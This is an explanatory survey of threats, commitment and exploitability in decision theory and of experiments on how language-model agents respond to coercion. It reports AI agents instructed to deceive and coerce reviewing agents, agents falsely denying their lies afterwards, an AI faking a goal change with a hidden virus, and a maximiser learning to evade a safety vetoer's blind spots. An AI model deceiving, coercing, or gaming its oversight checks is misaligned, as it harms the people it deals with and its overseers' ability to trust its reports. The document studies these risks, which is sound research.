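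Meeting the stricter standard may take far more computing power. Mansour and colleagues' method must track every complete plan. With three actions and ten situations, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans, and each further situation triples the number. They also analyse methods that need less computation but limit the opponent's profit less tightly, so a learner with little computing power might have to accept some extra exploitability.

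## Constraints and dispositions that do not bend to threats

In the game of Chicken, a learner with no swap regret still swerves for a driver who always goes straight, because swerving has a higher payoff than crashing, so better learning can't remove this weakness. If agents are exploitable because they respond to incentives that others set up, the obvious remedy is to stop responding to those incentives and make sure others know it.

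### The threat-ignorer on the island

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the case for a disposition to ignore threats in a story called "My Slavery". On an island, a master controls his slave by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The slave can't free himself by killing the master, because the bomb will explode unless the master regularly dials a secret number. But each man can see the other's dispositions, so if the slave could become someone who ignores threats, the master would know that further threats would fail. Since the master always fulfils his threats, a failed threat would kill him too, so he has a strong reason not to make one.

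Parfit thinks it would be rational for the slave to make this change, even if he could do so only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The master might still threaten him, but the risk is small and the slave will almost certainly gain his freedom. Even a large risk might be worth taking. If freedom is worth 100 to the slave, slavery 5 and death 0, then giving in costs him 95 and an explosion would cost him 100, so his critical probability is 95%.

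The plan works partly because the master was careless. He could have threatened in advance to ignore any change in the slave's character, and then the slave would have had less to gain from changing.

At the end of the story, the master briefly forgets that the slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the slave has just picked. The slave knows that the threat is real but refuses, and they both die. Parfit calls this refusal irrational because it is disastrous for the slave and better for no one. The coconut is worth almost nothing and the explosion is certain if the slave refuses, so the probability that the threat will be carried out is far above the critical probability. On Parfit's view, it can be rational to acquire a disposition (a settled tendency to act in a certain way) and irrational to act on it.

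### Whether the refusal has to be rational

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interest. At first he accepted that the slave should keep the coconut and die. *Bombs and Coconuts* follows his attempts to avoid that conclusion. His second version of this view required the agent to have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. The slave loses that reason once he hears the fatal threat, so he may hand over the coconut.

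Parfit then changes the example so that the slave would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better, so under Gauthier's second version it is rational for him to refuse, even though he would soon be free if he gave up the coconut. A third version, which Parfit suggests on Gauthier's behalf, requires the disposition to be in the agent's interest when he acts. This gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but it also allows people to break promises whenever they can do so secretly and profitably, and Gauthier's aim was to show that keeping such promises is rational.

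The master only needs to know whether the slave will refuse, not whether philosophers would call refusing "rational". But the dispute over rationality matters if the slave can reconsider. A slave who accepted Parfit's view and could still change his mind would hand over the coconut. If he were also transparent, the master would know this beforehand and could keep threatening him. To be safe, the slave must be unable or unwilling to reconsider. An updateless agent, which follows the plan that was best beforehand, might meet this condition.

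People may find it hard to acquire a disposition to refuse threats if they believe that refusing would be irrational. Gauthier argued that nobody could form an intention to retaliate against a nuclear attack while believing that retaliation would be irrational. Parfit replied that there are exceptions, such as the man who took a drug when the robber came, but agreed that believing refusal is rational might make the disposition easier to acquire. That belief could also be hard to acquire, because its usefulness is no evidence that it's true.

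A person who ignores threats can still cooperate with others. Parfit thinks that if everyone were transparent, each person would probably do best as a *trustworthy* threat-ignorer, who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for them. Others would trust such a person enough to make agreements with them, but couldn't use threats to enslave them.

### Making refusal part of what the agent wants

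A computer program might be able to acquire such a disposition by rewriting itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an AI that changes its utility function to place a large disutility on ever yielding to blackmail. It makes this change because it expects to achieve more of its original goals if blackmailers leave it alone. It still maximises expected value afterwards, but with a different utility function.

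Suppose Bob adds a penalty of K to his utility for giving in to a threat. He now refuses when

qH < d + K.

Alice threatens to destroy $10,000 of Bob's money unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob attaches a penalty K to giving in, and K is more than $9,000, he refuses even when he is certain that she will carry out the threat. But a large enough threat can still make him pay. If K is $100,000 and the threat has a 20% chance of being real, Bob gives in to a demand for $1,000 once the threatened harm exceeds $505,000.

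A limit on utility does matter here. If Bob can't lose more than B, a penalty larger than B for giving in protects him from every threat. If his possible losses have no limit, no finite penalty is enough, because someone can always threaten a larger loss, as in Pascal's mugging.

Potential blackmailers must also be able to observe the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show others its code, or let a trusted program inspect the code and report only the utility function. But the AI would do even better if it could fake the change, for example by hiding a virus that later restored its old goals. Other agents would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake.

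Being easy to read can also hurt an agent. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is weak will destroy it, one who knows that it's strong will leave, and one who is unsure will only raid the surrounding fields. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. It therefore loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker ignores its announcements and always raids the fields. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, its average loss is 50 if it can't lie and 10 if it can. An agent that wants others to know it will refuse to give in to threats would therefore do well to keep everything else private.

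An AI that can rewrite itself could also become a better blackmailer by giving itself a visible aversion to breaking its word. Parfit's master and slave both became harder to sway, but only the slave did so in self-defence.

### A rule that no stakes can outweigh

Kokotajlo has proposed a stricter defence, in which an otherwise standard expected-utility maximiser follows an absolute, or nearly absolute, rule against being exploited. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) would check whether each action the agent considers would amount to being exploited. The agent would reject any action that triggered the classifier strongly enough. Kokotajlo also considered giving exploitation a huge negative utility instead, and suspected that the two designs might be equivalent. They differ if losses are unlimited, because a large enough threat can outweigh any finite penalty but can't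 override a veto.

Philosophers have tried for decades to say how a veto should work when the agent is uncertain, usually with an absolute duty not to kill as their example. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others can become irrelevant to decisions or absurdly demanding when it's uncertain whether those reasons apply. If killing is infinitely bad, then any chance of killing is infinitely bad too, so driving carefully to work would be as bad as murder because it carries a small chance of killing someone.

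In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) tests several ways around this problem using the example of Gary, who is choosing how to get to work. If Gary must always take the smallest risk of killing someone, he can never leave the house. If he treats small risks as zero, he can drive, but he has no reason to prefer a nearly perfect self-driving car to an ordinary safe one.

Another model limits the value of everything other than the duty. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, use orthodox expected-utility theory to defend absolute priorities in this way. In Barrington's illustration, a killing is worth −10 million and all the ordinary benefits in the world together are worth less than 1,000. A maximiser with these values never accepts more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone for the sake of ordinary benefits, so it follows an absolute rule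 while maximising expected value.

Barrington objects that this model can't rank several duties properly. Suppose the first life Gary saves is worth 1 million units, but the total value of saving lives can't exceed 5 million. Gary runs a charity that will save 5 million people if he turns up at work. He could save one more person by driving a car that removes carbon from the air, at a cost of $1, which is worth one unit. But the charity's work has brought him so close to the limit that one more life is worth less than a dollar, so he keeps the dollar.

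Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, separates the duty from everything else. Each outcome x has a duty value D(x), which measures how far the agent upholds or violates its duties in that outcome. An option a that leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ passes the filter if

p₁D(x₁) + … + pₙD(xₙ) ≥ t,

where t is a fixed threshold. The agent discards every option that fails, and then picks the remaining option with the highest expected value. If a killing has a duty value of −10 million and t is −1,000, the filter removes any option with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. If breaking a promise is worth −10,000, it removes any option with more than a 10% chance of that. No benefit can bring a discarded option back.

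Barrington developed this model for moral duties, but it also fits Kokotajlo's rule. Suppose giving in to a threat has a duty value of −100 for Bob, and his threshold is −5. If c is the chance that a demand is backed by a threat, paying has an expected duty value of −100c, so Bob rules it out whenever c is above 5%. The size of the threatened harm doesn't affect this calculation. He can therefore have unbounded utility and still refuse the mugger who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. He'd still pay to repair faulty wiring, because nobody is threatening him with a fire.

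### What a threshold leaves open

Bob's rule allows him to take small risks of giving in to a threat, so an exploiter could disguise one large demand as many small ones. If each of 25 requests has an independent 4% chance of being backed by a threat, the rule allows Bob to grant each one, but by granting them all he would give in to one threat on average. Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses the same difficulty for a rule against killing, and suggests making the rule stricter as the agent takes more risks. To apply this, Bob would need to keep a record of the risks he has already taken.

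The 2023 paper uses a slightly different model, in which the agent rounds the expected weight of its duties and uses expected value only to break ties. One of its examples shows how odd a threshold can be. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with exactly one chamber loaded. If the loaded chamber is chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill her, and not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it's any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody will die either way.

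Suppose that a 1% risk of killing someone is acceptable. Ronnie should then pull the trigger, because doing so might save many people. But he would change his mind whichever chamber he learned was loaded. If it was chamber 1, he shouldn't pull the trigger, since saving any number of people couldn't justify certainly killing Amber. If it was another chamber, he still shouldn't, since he would be frightening her for nothing.

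This violates one of the standard conditions for expected-value maximisation. Barrington answers that it isn't irrational, because an absolutist doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone. Barrington also says that training won't push an AI to abandon its constraints to avoid sure-loss trades, if the training punishes violations even when they turn out well. Even so, Ronnie is exploitable. If 1,000 people are at risk, pulling the trigger prevents almost ten deaths on average, and he would lose the chance to prevent them if he found out where the bullet was. Someone who knows where it is could charge him a lot to keep quiet.

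### Recognising exploitation

Any such rule depends on a definition of exploitation, which is hard to give. Bentham tried to ban muggings without being able to define them. Miller and colleagues compare a player who won't accept less than $80 of a shared $100 with one who insists on $50 and a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. All three refuse to deal unless they get what they ask for. The first looks like a blackmailer, but an AI that refused to deal with any of them couldn't buy the latte.

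Kokotajlo recognised that an opponent might find adversarial examples, meaning exploitation that the classifier mistakes for something harmless, and that the classifier might also reject harmless deals. Suppose Bob receives 1,000 honest offers a year, each worth $50 to him, and the classifier wrongly rejects 4% of them. He loses $2,000 a year. If he would otherwise pay people like Alice $1,000 each, the rule is worth having only if it prevents more than two such payments a year.

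Kokotajlo thought adversarial examples might not be a serious problem in practice, because an opponent far more intelligent than the agent, or able to simulate it in detail, would probably defeat it anyway. The classifier could also count any suspiciously clever search for loopholes as exploitation, so the agent would be vulnerable only if it didn't know someone was simulating it. Kokotajlo suggested letting the agent revise its definition of exploitation over time, as courts reinterpret a constitution, while applying the current definition to its own reasoning so that an exploiter couldn't take advantage of the revisions. He also suggested learning from history, since many cultures have developed ideas of fairness that help people with different interests deal with each other.

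An agent could also work against its own classifier. Barrington describes a system with a maximiser, which looks for actions with a high reward, and a vetoer, which blocks those that carry an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. The maximiser gradually learns which suggestions the vetoer will reject and stops making them. This saves effort, but it leaves the maximiser searching for rewarding actions that the vetoer allows. If the vetoer has a blind spot, the maximiser may find it without outside help. Barrington gives the example of an AI that is forbidden to kill people but has an incentive to make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

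An exploiter might do the same from outside by offering the maximiser large rewards for unusual actions. The harder the maximiser searches, the more likely it is to find an action that the vetoer has misjudged. An agent that considers only a few familiar options might be safer with the same vetoer, although it would be worse at spotting a disguised threat.

### Threateners who are already committed

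Even a perfect classifier can't stop people from carrying out threats. One critic of Kokotajlo's proposal argued that the rule protects an agent only if potential exploiters respond to incentives. They might instead reason, as the agent does, that anyone willing to compromise will lose bargaining power, and so adopt a rule against accepting fair terms. They might also avoid learning about the agent's rule, for fear that knowing it would make them back down.

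Kokotajlo answered that such opponents would be harming the agent, not exploiting it. The critic accepted this, but called it trivially true that an agent which never concedes to bullies can't be exploited by them, and said the hard part is avoiding exploitation without suffering something worse. The critic also said that an opponent who takes a great loss to punish a refusal isn't necessarily stupid, since it may be carrying out a commitment that seemed advantageous at the time.

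Suppose that 100 people could threaten a company, and that each would demand $1,000 and could do $10,000 of damage. If the company always pays, all of them threaten it, and it loses $100,000. If everyone knows that it never pays, those who respond to incentives leave it alone, and only those who have already bound themselves to carry out the threat do any damage. Never paying therefore loses the company less money as long as fewer than ten people have bound themselves in this way.

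| Threateners already committed | Company's loss if it always pays | Company's loss if it never pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The company should refuse if fewer than 10% of the 100 threateners are already committed. This limit equals the critical probability in each case, because both are d/H. If each threatener made the same demand but could do $1 million of damage, the limit would fall to 0.1%, and a single committed threatener among the 100 would make refusal the worse policy. Refusal is therefore much safer against small threats than against catastrophic ones.

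Once an agent has adopted the rule, it will refuse threats of any size, but unbounded utility may lead it to reject the rule in the first place. If it chooses its rules by their expected value, it must consider the small chance that some opponent is already committed to punishing refusal with an astronomically large harm. This is the same calculation that made it pay Pascal's mugger.

Kokotajlo agreed that a forward-looking agent would adopt the rule only if it expected to meet few such opponents, and that nobody could guarantee this. He and the critic also agreed that something probably favours fairness. The critic thought that only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would commit to pointless punishment, but noted that nobody knows what a badly designed AI might want.

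Two agents with such rules can also end up in conflict when neither intends to exploit the other, like Kokotajlo's two AI systems with different definitions of bullying. The critic's preferred safeguard was a safe Pareto improvement, which leaves no side worse off. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, these improvements can make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. But AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in incompatible commitments before adopting one.

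### Whether refusal survives selection

Kokotajlo expects forward-looking agents to become rare. Being one is a "repulsor state", which agents tend to leave, because anyone who understands commitment races has a reason to change. He adds that people and AI systems are unlikely to start out forward-looking unless somebody designs them that way, because evolution or learning will already have given them defences against exploitation. As more agents acquire such defences, bullying becomes less rewarding, and others may combine against bullies.

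A simple model shows when this could happen. Suppose a population consists of payers, who always give in to threats, and refusers, who never do. Each starts with $10,000, and those who end up with more money have more imitators. Alice meets them one at a time and can bind herself to carry out her usual threat.

If Alice can tell the two types apart, she threatens only the payers. They end up with $9,000 and the refusers keep $10,000, so refusers spread. If she can't tell them apart, she threatens everyone as long as more than a third are payers. The payers still end up with $9,000, but the refusers lose everything and gradually disappear. If fewer than a third are payers, she threatens nobody. The refusers then protect the payers too and gain no advantage over them, so the share of payers can drift back above a third.

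Alice might also recognise only some of the refusers, leave those alone and threaten everyone else. If she recognises a refuser with probability v, refusers lose an average of (1 − v) × $10,000, while payers lose $1,000. Refusers do better only if v is above 90%. The more harm Alice can do relative to what she demands, the more reliably she must recognise refusers for them to do better than payers.

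This supports an objection by DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Selection favours agents that others treat well after observing them, not agents that make choices harmful to themselves merely because those choices would have helped if others had foreseen them. Even if an agent has learned from earlier encounters that visible commitments help, DiGiovanni sees no good reason to expect it to keep refusing to give in when an opponent knows nothing about its commitments. Evolution or training could leave an agent with a general habit of refusing, but there is pressure against that habit each time an opponent fails to foresee a refusal and punishes the agent for it.

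Miller and colleagues describe a setting where selection would be much stronger. Many AI systems compete for the resources they need to survive, all have the same technology, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and they can't agree to compete less. Any system that gives up a little more of its original goal to become a better ally or a less attractive target gains an advantage. Miller and colleagues expect the survivors to end up with almost the same utility function, with little connection to their original goals. By contrast, an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to change, because it wouldn't depend on how others treated it.

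These arguments describe possible pressures but don't measure their strength. Kokotajlo finds some informal evidence from human society mildly reassuring. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. If so, people are safe largely because of the police and courts, and much less because they are themselves disposed to refuse.

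Another participant was less reassured, pointing out that governments often negotiate with terrorists and that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better at resisting threats. Today's exploiters also have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, as Parfit's master did, because they need the victims' labour and want to avoid rebellion. An AI could demand that its victims build a successor loyal to it and hand over control, and then it would no longer need them.

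## How language-model agents respond to coercion

Language models learn from text that people wrote and don't calculate every consequence of a choice, so they are limited agents. Because they also follow instructions, researchers can tell a model to act as a maximiser and see whether it becomes easier to exploit.

### Low offers in the Ultimatum game

In the Ultimatum game, a responder that looks only at consequences accepts any offer above zero. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies found that language models reject low offers, as people do, unless instructed to act as purely rational maximisers. How closely they match people depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

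Greater reasoning ability may have a similar effect to that instruction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. In one, models with greater reasoning ability played the Ultimatum game more like the theoretical solution than like people. In that solution the proposer offers almost nothing and the responder accepts, so these models behaved more like Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards.

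This weakness of maximisers doesn't depend on unbounded utility, since only a few units are at stake, or on exact calculation, since the instruction to maximise gives the model no extra computing power. A limited system can apparently acquire the weakness by imitating a maximiser.

### Surrogate goals

The most detailed experiment on threats against language models tests surrogate goals, which are meant to make failed threats harmless. A surrogate goal is an extra concern that someone gives an AI agent to draw threats away from what that person really values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 post by Tobias Baumann.

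Suppose Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys Bob's $10,000. Bob lets an AI agent handle his dealings with her, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about her pressing the button. Alice can now threaten to burn the $500 instead, which costs her the same to carry out and works equally well on the agent. If the agent refuses her demand and she burns the money, Bob keeps his $10,000.

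The surrogate goal leaves Bob exactly as exploitable as before. If he would have paid Alice $1,000 to leave the button alone, he will now pay her $1,000 not to burn her money. The surrogate goal only removes the damage from threats that fail. Refusing to give in to threats would spare him the payment but not that damage.

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves neither side worse off. But DiGiovanni (2026) points out in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that people who know failed threats will do them no harm may demand more, and opponents who expect this may refuse the arrangement. The threatener also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. If the agent cares equally about both threats, the threatener has no reason to choose the harmless one, so DiGiovanni describes a version in which the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate.

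Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested the version with equal concern, which they expected to be harder to build. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers asked each model 20 times per scenario whether the victim should give in, to estimate the probability that it would say yes.

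### What the instructions already decided

The prompt instructed the models to maximise expected utility and to act only for the victim's benefit. They were to ignore empty or harmless threats and "ALWAYS give in to highly effective threats". A threat counted as effective if it was likely enough to be carried out and would harm the victim far more than meeting the demand would, which is the critical-probability condition in words. The prompt's examples included a kidnapper who demands a ransom and a hacker who threatens to publish a company's customer data.

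Oesterheld and colleagues added these instructions because of how models behaved in early trials. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which meant they already treated surrogate and ordinary threats alike and left nothing to test. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as readily as they gave in to ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that this comes from the training text, because if a character in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the other character probably has some reason to prevent it.

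The prompt told the models when to give in, so their rates of giving in don't show how they would respond to threats without that instruction. The early trials are more informative, although the researchers describe them only briefly. Neither pattern fits an agent that follows payoffs. A model that never gives in ignores a large part of its user's incentives, and one that gives in to pointless threats is more exploitable than any maximiser, because the threatener doesn't need a way to hurt it.

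The prompt may also have blurred threats with warnings. One of its examples of an effective threat is an employee who wants a raise and would otherwise join a competitor. If the competitor pays better, leaving would be good for the employee, so on Parfit's definition this is a warning. A model that learns to give in to both may not learn how threats differ from warnings.

### Three ways to build in a surrogate goal

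The researchers compared three main methods. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the desired answers. The last column shows how much each method changed the models' choices in 1,216 other scenarios, in which money might burn but nobody made a threat.

| Method | How it works | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
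| Single prompt | Explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| Three steps | Separate prompts detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and answer that | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones | Best | About 9% |

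A fourth method fine-tuned a model only for the translation step, and it also beat the single prompt. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. For full fine-tuning, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. GPT-3.5 did badly at the three-step method because it refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

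Keeping the three steps separate stops the model from undoing its own surrogate goal. A model that knows Alice will only burn her own money may reason that Bob is safe and refuse to pay. Refusing would be better for Bob once Alice has made the threat, but she would then have no reason to give up her button. In the last step, the model sees only the translated threat, so this reasoning can't influence its answer.

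The other scenarios matter because Bob doesn't want an agent that spends his money on preventing all burning of money. The agent should change its response to burning money only when the burning is part of a threat. This is the reverse of an agent that pays to repair faulty wiring but refuses to pay Alice. The three-step method came close to the desired behaviour without changing the stakes or limiting the model's utility, so a model's response to a threat can be adjusted separately from its response to the same event without a threat.

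### When one agent threatens another

In the surrogate-goal experiment, a model read about a threat and advised the victim, whereas in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) the model was the target. In the paper's three oversight settings, one agent asks another to approve something that breaks the rules: a project that violates privacy law, code with a security flaw, or a scientific report that departs from its registered plan. The reviewing agent has the relevant rules and can check the facts.

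The researchers told the first agent to get approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, it also had tools to create difficulties for the reviewer or put a named person's reputation or finances at risk. The reviewer received alerts about the first agent's actions, so it had reason to take further threats seriously. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini, and the first agents included other Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. The researchers ran each combination of models and scenario 100 times with each instruction and 100 times without any.

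The table gives the increase in approvals over the runs without such an instruction, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Runs in which the agent followed the instruction | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Persuade | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Coerce | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Much of the gap between the two figures for coercion comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because it excludes different kinds of runs from the two groups being compared. Without this problem, the estimated effect of attempting coercion is 9.5 points, or about 6 after a further correction.

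Even the smaller effect may not come from threats. The ordinary runs ended with the reviewer's first decision, but in the coercion runs the first agent could keep trying after a rejection, which gave the reviewer more chances to approve. False claims also appeared in 42% of the coercion runs. Coercion had no detectable effect in the privacy setting, but across all runs it raised approvals by 13.9 points for code and 8.6 for the scientific reports.

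Agents that threatened more didn't get more approvals. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in these settings, yet reviewers approved its requests 18% of the time. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of its runs and did no better. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and got approval in 13% and 12% of them. The agents also differed in how well they argued, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of threats, but it gives little sign that reviewers gave in to threats.

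In a fourth setting, closer to ordinary bargaining, two agents arranged a meeting for their users. When told to coerce, the first agent got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive runs ended without a meeting, mostly when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the other party. Coercion therefore exploited some targets and left both sides worse off with others, as in Chicken. Persuasion had a similar but weaker effect, with the first agent getting its preferred time in 36.3% of runs and 34.9% ending without a meeting. Some of the effect of coercion may therefore come from an agent refusing to compromise.

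### What the reviewers said about the threats

When reviewers approved a request after a threat, their messages contained 71 sentences that mentioned the threat or its consequences, but none gave either as a reason for approving. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said 77% of the time that it had no bearing on their assessment. In 13% of its rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

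Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for the approvals. The reviewers may have found the arguments convincing and ignored the threats. Or the arguments may have given them a respectable way to yield to the threats, as leaders sometimes need an excuse to back down without seeming weak. Of the 943 approvals, 99.7% came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case, so their timing doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

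The reviewers' silence about threats is weak evidence that threats didn't matter. Their job was to apply a written policy, and a reviewer who wrote "I approved this because you threatened me" would be recording a breach of it. A model trained on professional writing has also seen few reviews that give such a reason. An experiment could test whether threats matter by sending every reviewer the same arguments and threatening a randomly chosen half. If the threatened reviewers approved more often, the threats would have had an effect, whatever reasons the reviewers gave.

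The same study gives another reason to distrust what models report about themselves. After each run, the researchers asked the first agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false. Among agents that had made false claims while trying to deceive, the share that admitted it ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some may have believed their claims, since the researchers counted any statement that contradicted the documents as false, but such a wide range still makes self-reports a poor measure of what happened.

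### Threats in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each player wrote out its reasoning, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

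The players made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Their opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of these threats (27%). No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. De-escalation only meant less aggression, so the threats rarely made the other side hand anything over.

Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to surrender, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The scoring may also have contributed, because players won or lost by territory, and a threat to destroy cities might have mattered little to a player whose only goal was to win. A high critical probability would then be enough to explain why they refused to concede.

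The players' behaviour also did not always match their written reasoning. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, and its opponents described it as a bluffer. Claude made only 34 and followed through more reliably. An opponent that lowered its estimate of q for a known bluffer should have given in to GPT-5.2 less often, but GPT-5.2's threats led to de-escalation 27% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude's. The two models made their threats in different situations, which could hide a real difference.

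GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak level of escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne concludes that the model's trained restraint works as a high threshold, not a prohibition. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the change.

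### How much depends on wording

Language models' choices depend partly on how a situation is described, which would not affect an exact maximiser if the odds and payoffs stayed the same. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 simulated games in which the United States puts pressure on Denmark over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the situation was described in coercive terms, by amounts that varied with the model, its role and the language. Models that gave more weight to fairness and reciprocity were more likely to cooperate or resist, and those that gave more weight to material power were more likely to escalate.

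*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) presents a test that uses numbers instead of descriptions. Two models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the experimenters multiply every payoff by the same constant, such as 0.1. This scaling would not change the choices of an agent that maximises those payoffs, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it affects how much language models cooperate. An exploiter might therefore be able to influence a model by changing how large the numbers look.

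*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different companies and generations play competitive games in increasingly similar ways but still differ in how much they cooperate. Findings about how one model responds to threats may therefore not hold for its successor.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) matched language models against 240 well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models were cooperative, retaliated when provoked, and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. Retaliation could protect them from extortion strategies, but quick adjustment could make them easier to extort, as it does payoff-following learners.

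### A test that would separate threats from other dangers

The behavioural test requires comparing a threat with a natural danger that has the same odds and losses, which Oesterheld, Smith and Payne and their colleagues did not do. A reviewer that ignores a threat may be disposed to resist threats, or it may give no weight to what is threatened. Models that accept low offers when told to maximise are responding to incentives that someone else has set, but an offer in the Ultimatum Game has no natural danger to compare it with.

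Existing methods would be enough to run the test. A model could manage Bob's $10,000 and decide whether to spend $1,000 on repairing his wiring or on paying Alice, with the risk of losing everything set at 5%, 20% or 50%. The threat would be secret and unrepeatable. Half the runs would include an instruction to maximise expected value, and none would include instructions about giving in to threats. Comparing the model's spending decisions, rather than its stated reasons, across the two halves would show how much the instruction to maximise increased its willingness to pay Alice.
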